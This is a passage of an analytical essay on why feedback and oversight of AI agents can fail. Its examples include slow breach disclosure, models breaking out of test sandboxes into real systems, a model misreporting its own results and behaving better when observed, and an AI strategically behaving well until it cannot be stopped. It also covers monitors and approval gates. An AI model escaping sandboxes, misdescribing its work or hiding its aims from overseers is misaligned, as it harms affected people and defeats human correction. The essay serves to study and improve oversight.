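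The government learned of the breach only in September. OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays in Canberra. During those months, the people who could repair the portal did not know that it needed repair, and somebody else could have got in the same way. This loop delay had little to do with how fast anyone could switch off the agent.

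Anthropic took longer to discover its own incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, and nine days later its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three breaches. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. In August the company found a fourth breach, dating from January, in the missed transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and no further case of similar severity was found.

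The January breach therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, although a complete record of it existed throughout. In the terms of the data-rate theorem, the sensor had collected the information but it never reached the controller. Anthropic found three of the four cases within days of starting to look, so much of this delay was avoidable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 cites the recent incidents as the reason it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low.

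### Thirty actions in a minute

A short example shows what a delay costs when an agent works quickly. All its numbers are invented. An agent tidies a company's customer records and takes one action every 2 seconds. When it starts doing harm, a monitoring program raises an alarm, an employee reads the alarm and presses a stop button, and the agent halts 60 seconds after its first harmful action. In that time it takes

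60 / 2 = 30 actions

| Arrangement | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|
| As described | 30 |
| The monitor stops the agent itself, in 10 seconds | 5 |
| The agent acts once every 20 seconds | 3 |
| Ten agents share the same fault | 300 |
| Nobody notices for 90 days | About 3.9 million |

Making the loop six times faster or the agent six times slower divides the damage by six. The last row shows why the alarm matters more than the stop button.

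How serious 30 actions are depends on whether feedback can still correct their effects. If the agent puts wrong postcodes into a database that the company backs up every hour, someone can restore the backup and lose an hour's work. If it sends 30 customers each other's medical letters, stopping it after the thirtieth can't undo the disclosures.

Operators therefore have to check irreversible actions before they happen. Suppose that an agent's actions take 2 seconds each, that one in 50 is irreversible, and that the software holds each irreversible action until a reviewer approves it, which takes 30 seconds. Work that used to take the agent 100 seconds now takes 130. Ten such agents would send a request every 13 seconds on average, which would keep more than two reviewers constantly busy. If a reviewer had to approve every action, each would take 32 seconds instead of 2, and the agent would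 be 16 times slower.

The saving depends on correctly sorting reversible actions from irreversible ones, which is difficult. For example, a wrong address in a database is reversible only until another program prints it on a parcel. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially after approving several hundred harmless requests in a row.

Developers already use checks of this kind. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe an "auto mode" in many Anthropic products that checks an agent's actions before they run. A program can do this much faster than a person, though its judgement may be worse.

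Another option is to remove the agent's ability to take the irreversible action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual security safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped providing internet access as standard in these tests.

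### Slowing the system to the speed of its controllers

Engineers who cannot shorten a loop delay can still try to make deviations grow more slowly. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something like this for AI development as a whole. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out what Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, calls a five-part vision for AI legislation. One part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

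The wait matters because a model that helps to build its successor can pass on its faults. It gives people time to discover a fault and correct it before the next generation is under way. To judge whether the proposed wait is long enough, one can compare it with how long it took to discover such faults in 2026.

| Step in the loop | Time taken | Finished within the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | Yes |
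| From the release of Fable 5 to its return with a new filter | About 3 weeks | Yes |
| From the Medicare breach to its disclosure | Nearly 3 months | Not within 60 days, perhaps within 90 |
| From Anthropic's January breach to its discovery | About 7 months | No |

The wait is therefore long enough for planned tests and for repairing a known fault, but it would have been too short to find the fault that nobody was looking for. METR calls the assessment in the first row preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic.

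Critics object on several grounds. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that such rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford months of mandatory testing more easily than small ones. A national law would also not bind developers in other countries, who could use the wait to catch up. And every delay postpones any benefits of the next model, such as finding security holes before criminals do.

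The wait also faces technical objections. It would apply to a "much stronger" model, and somebody would have to decide which models qualify. Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 followed 69 days later. METR considers Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can verify. A developer could avoid the wait by presenting such steps as modest upgrades, although together they add up to a much stronger model.

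A wait of a fixed number of days also achieves less as research speeds up. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, researchers using the older models would do in a 90-day wait what would have taken about 170 days without AI. The wait would delay only the newest model's contribution.

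These are good reasons to doubt the particular number, but the principle still holds, because a feedback loop will fail if the system changes faster than people can examine it, even if everything else works. Instead of waiting a fixed time, it would make more sense to start the next generation once testers have finished and the developer has searched its records. The weakness of this rule is that a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to declare the checks finished before they are.

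### A system that plans around its operators

The possibility of strategic behaviour is a better argument than chaos or irreducibility that feedback will fail against advanced AI. A cold draught doesn't change in response to being measured, but a system with aims of its own could take its operators' measurements into account, behave well while they can correct it, and act once they no longer can. Measuring its behaviour more often would not help, because the deviation that matters would be in the system's intentions while its measured behaviour stayed normal.

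Greater capability makes this worse because the system gets better at recognising when people are watching and finds options that its operators never thought of. By Ashby's law, the operators then need a wider range of responses. Correction might even select for concealment, because if developers retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, the faults that remain are the ones they did not catch, much as in Google's training run.

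Some evidence already supports parts of this. Fable 5.2 behaved better when told of a benchmark. In peralice's tests, it also misdescribed its own work, giving numbers that differed from those in its code, and did so convincingly enough that peralice at first suspected the grading program. O'Rahilly and Kaviani expect more capable models to get better at escaping sandboxes. OpenAI's models escaped theirs through a previously unknown software flaw, so a limit on access can fail if the software that enforces it is flawed.

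However, the argument applies only to a system that has aims its operators would oppose and pursues them over time, and a system can be capable without doing either. The incidents of 2026 look more like excessive persistence at an assigned task. The agent in the Medicare portal was doing health research, and the Claude models that broke into real systems were taking a test that asked them to break into simulated ones. If describing the rules to a model makes it stay inside its sandbox more often, then it was not determined to get out. This is decent evidence about current models but much weaker evidence about later ones, because a strategic system would also look harmless for as long as that served its aims.

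Operators can also use measurements that don't depend on the system's own reports. A log of network traffic records a connection whether or not the agent mentions it. Tools for reading a model's internal states can reveal that it represents its situation as a possible test, even when its text doesn't mention one. These tools are still imperfect, and developers who trained models to score well on them would risk repeating Google's accident.

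Operators can also handicap an AI system. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player, and operators decide the system's tasks, its permissions and how fast it may act. They can run a thousand copies through slightly different tests, while the system has to guess each time whether the consequences are real. But the handicap has to grow with the gap in skill, and each restriction makes the system less useful, so operators will be under pressure to relax the restrictions.

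Other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, faster than people can. Like the diverse agents that Zenil's group proposed, they help only if they can act in time and do not share the faults of the system they monitor.

The strategic argument therefore depends on three conditions. Feedback fails if a system has an aim its operators would block, can tell when they are able to block it, and can take a harmful action that they cannot undo. Operators have the most influence over the third condition, because they can withhold the action or require approval for it. They can test for the second, though the evidence from Fable 5.2 is not encouraging. A system's aims are the hardest to establish, and an operator who gives an agent unchecked access to irreversible actions is relying on it having no aim the operator would block.

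### Which failures come from unpredictability?

One way to check whether chaos or irreducibility caused a failure is to imagine the same events with a fully predictable program in place of the AI. If the failure would still have happened, neither was the cause. For example, if a predictable ten-line script had copied the files from the Medicare portal, the government would still have learned of the breach in September.

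| Cause | Example | Possible with a simple, predictable program? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | A slight rewording changes which file an agent deletes | No | Frequent checks, and limits that hold for any wording |
| Irreducibility | Nobody can know the result of a long computation without running it | No | Running it first and holding the output |
| Adaptation to the controller | A model stops mentioning its shortcuts | Yes, if the program learns | A second measurement that plays no part in training |
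| Strategy | A system behaves well until nobody can stop it | Yes, if it can tell when people are watching | Limits on access, and measurements it cannot alter |
| Delay | A breach in June comes to light in September | Yes | Faster monitoring and disclosure, or a slower system |
| Irreversibility | An agent sends a confidential letter to a stranger | Yes | Approval beforehand |

Anthropic traced its four breaches to a wrongly configured connection, and Google traced its spoiled measurement to a penalty in the wrong place. Neither explanation involves growing errors or computations that have no shortcut. A mathematical proof that these models were or were not irreducible would not have prevented or explained any of the incidents.

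Unpredictability still makes some of the other failures worse. Sensitivity to wording makes each clean test less informative, and checking the result of an irreducible computation adds to the delay.

An operator has the fewest options when nobody can forecast an agent's next action, inspect it in time or undo it. A trading agent that must place orders within a millisecond is close to this. No employee can approve an order that quickly, and the money is gone once another trader has accepted the order. The agent's owner can still rely on a spending limit in the payment software, because checking an order against the limit takes almost no time.
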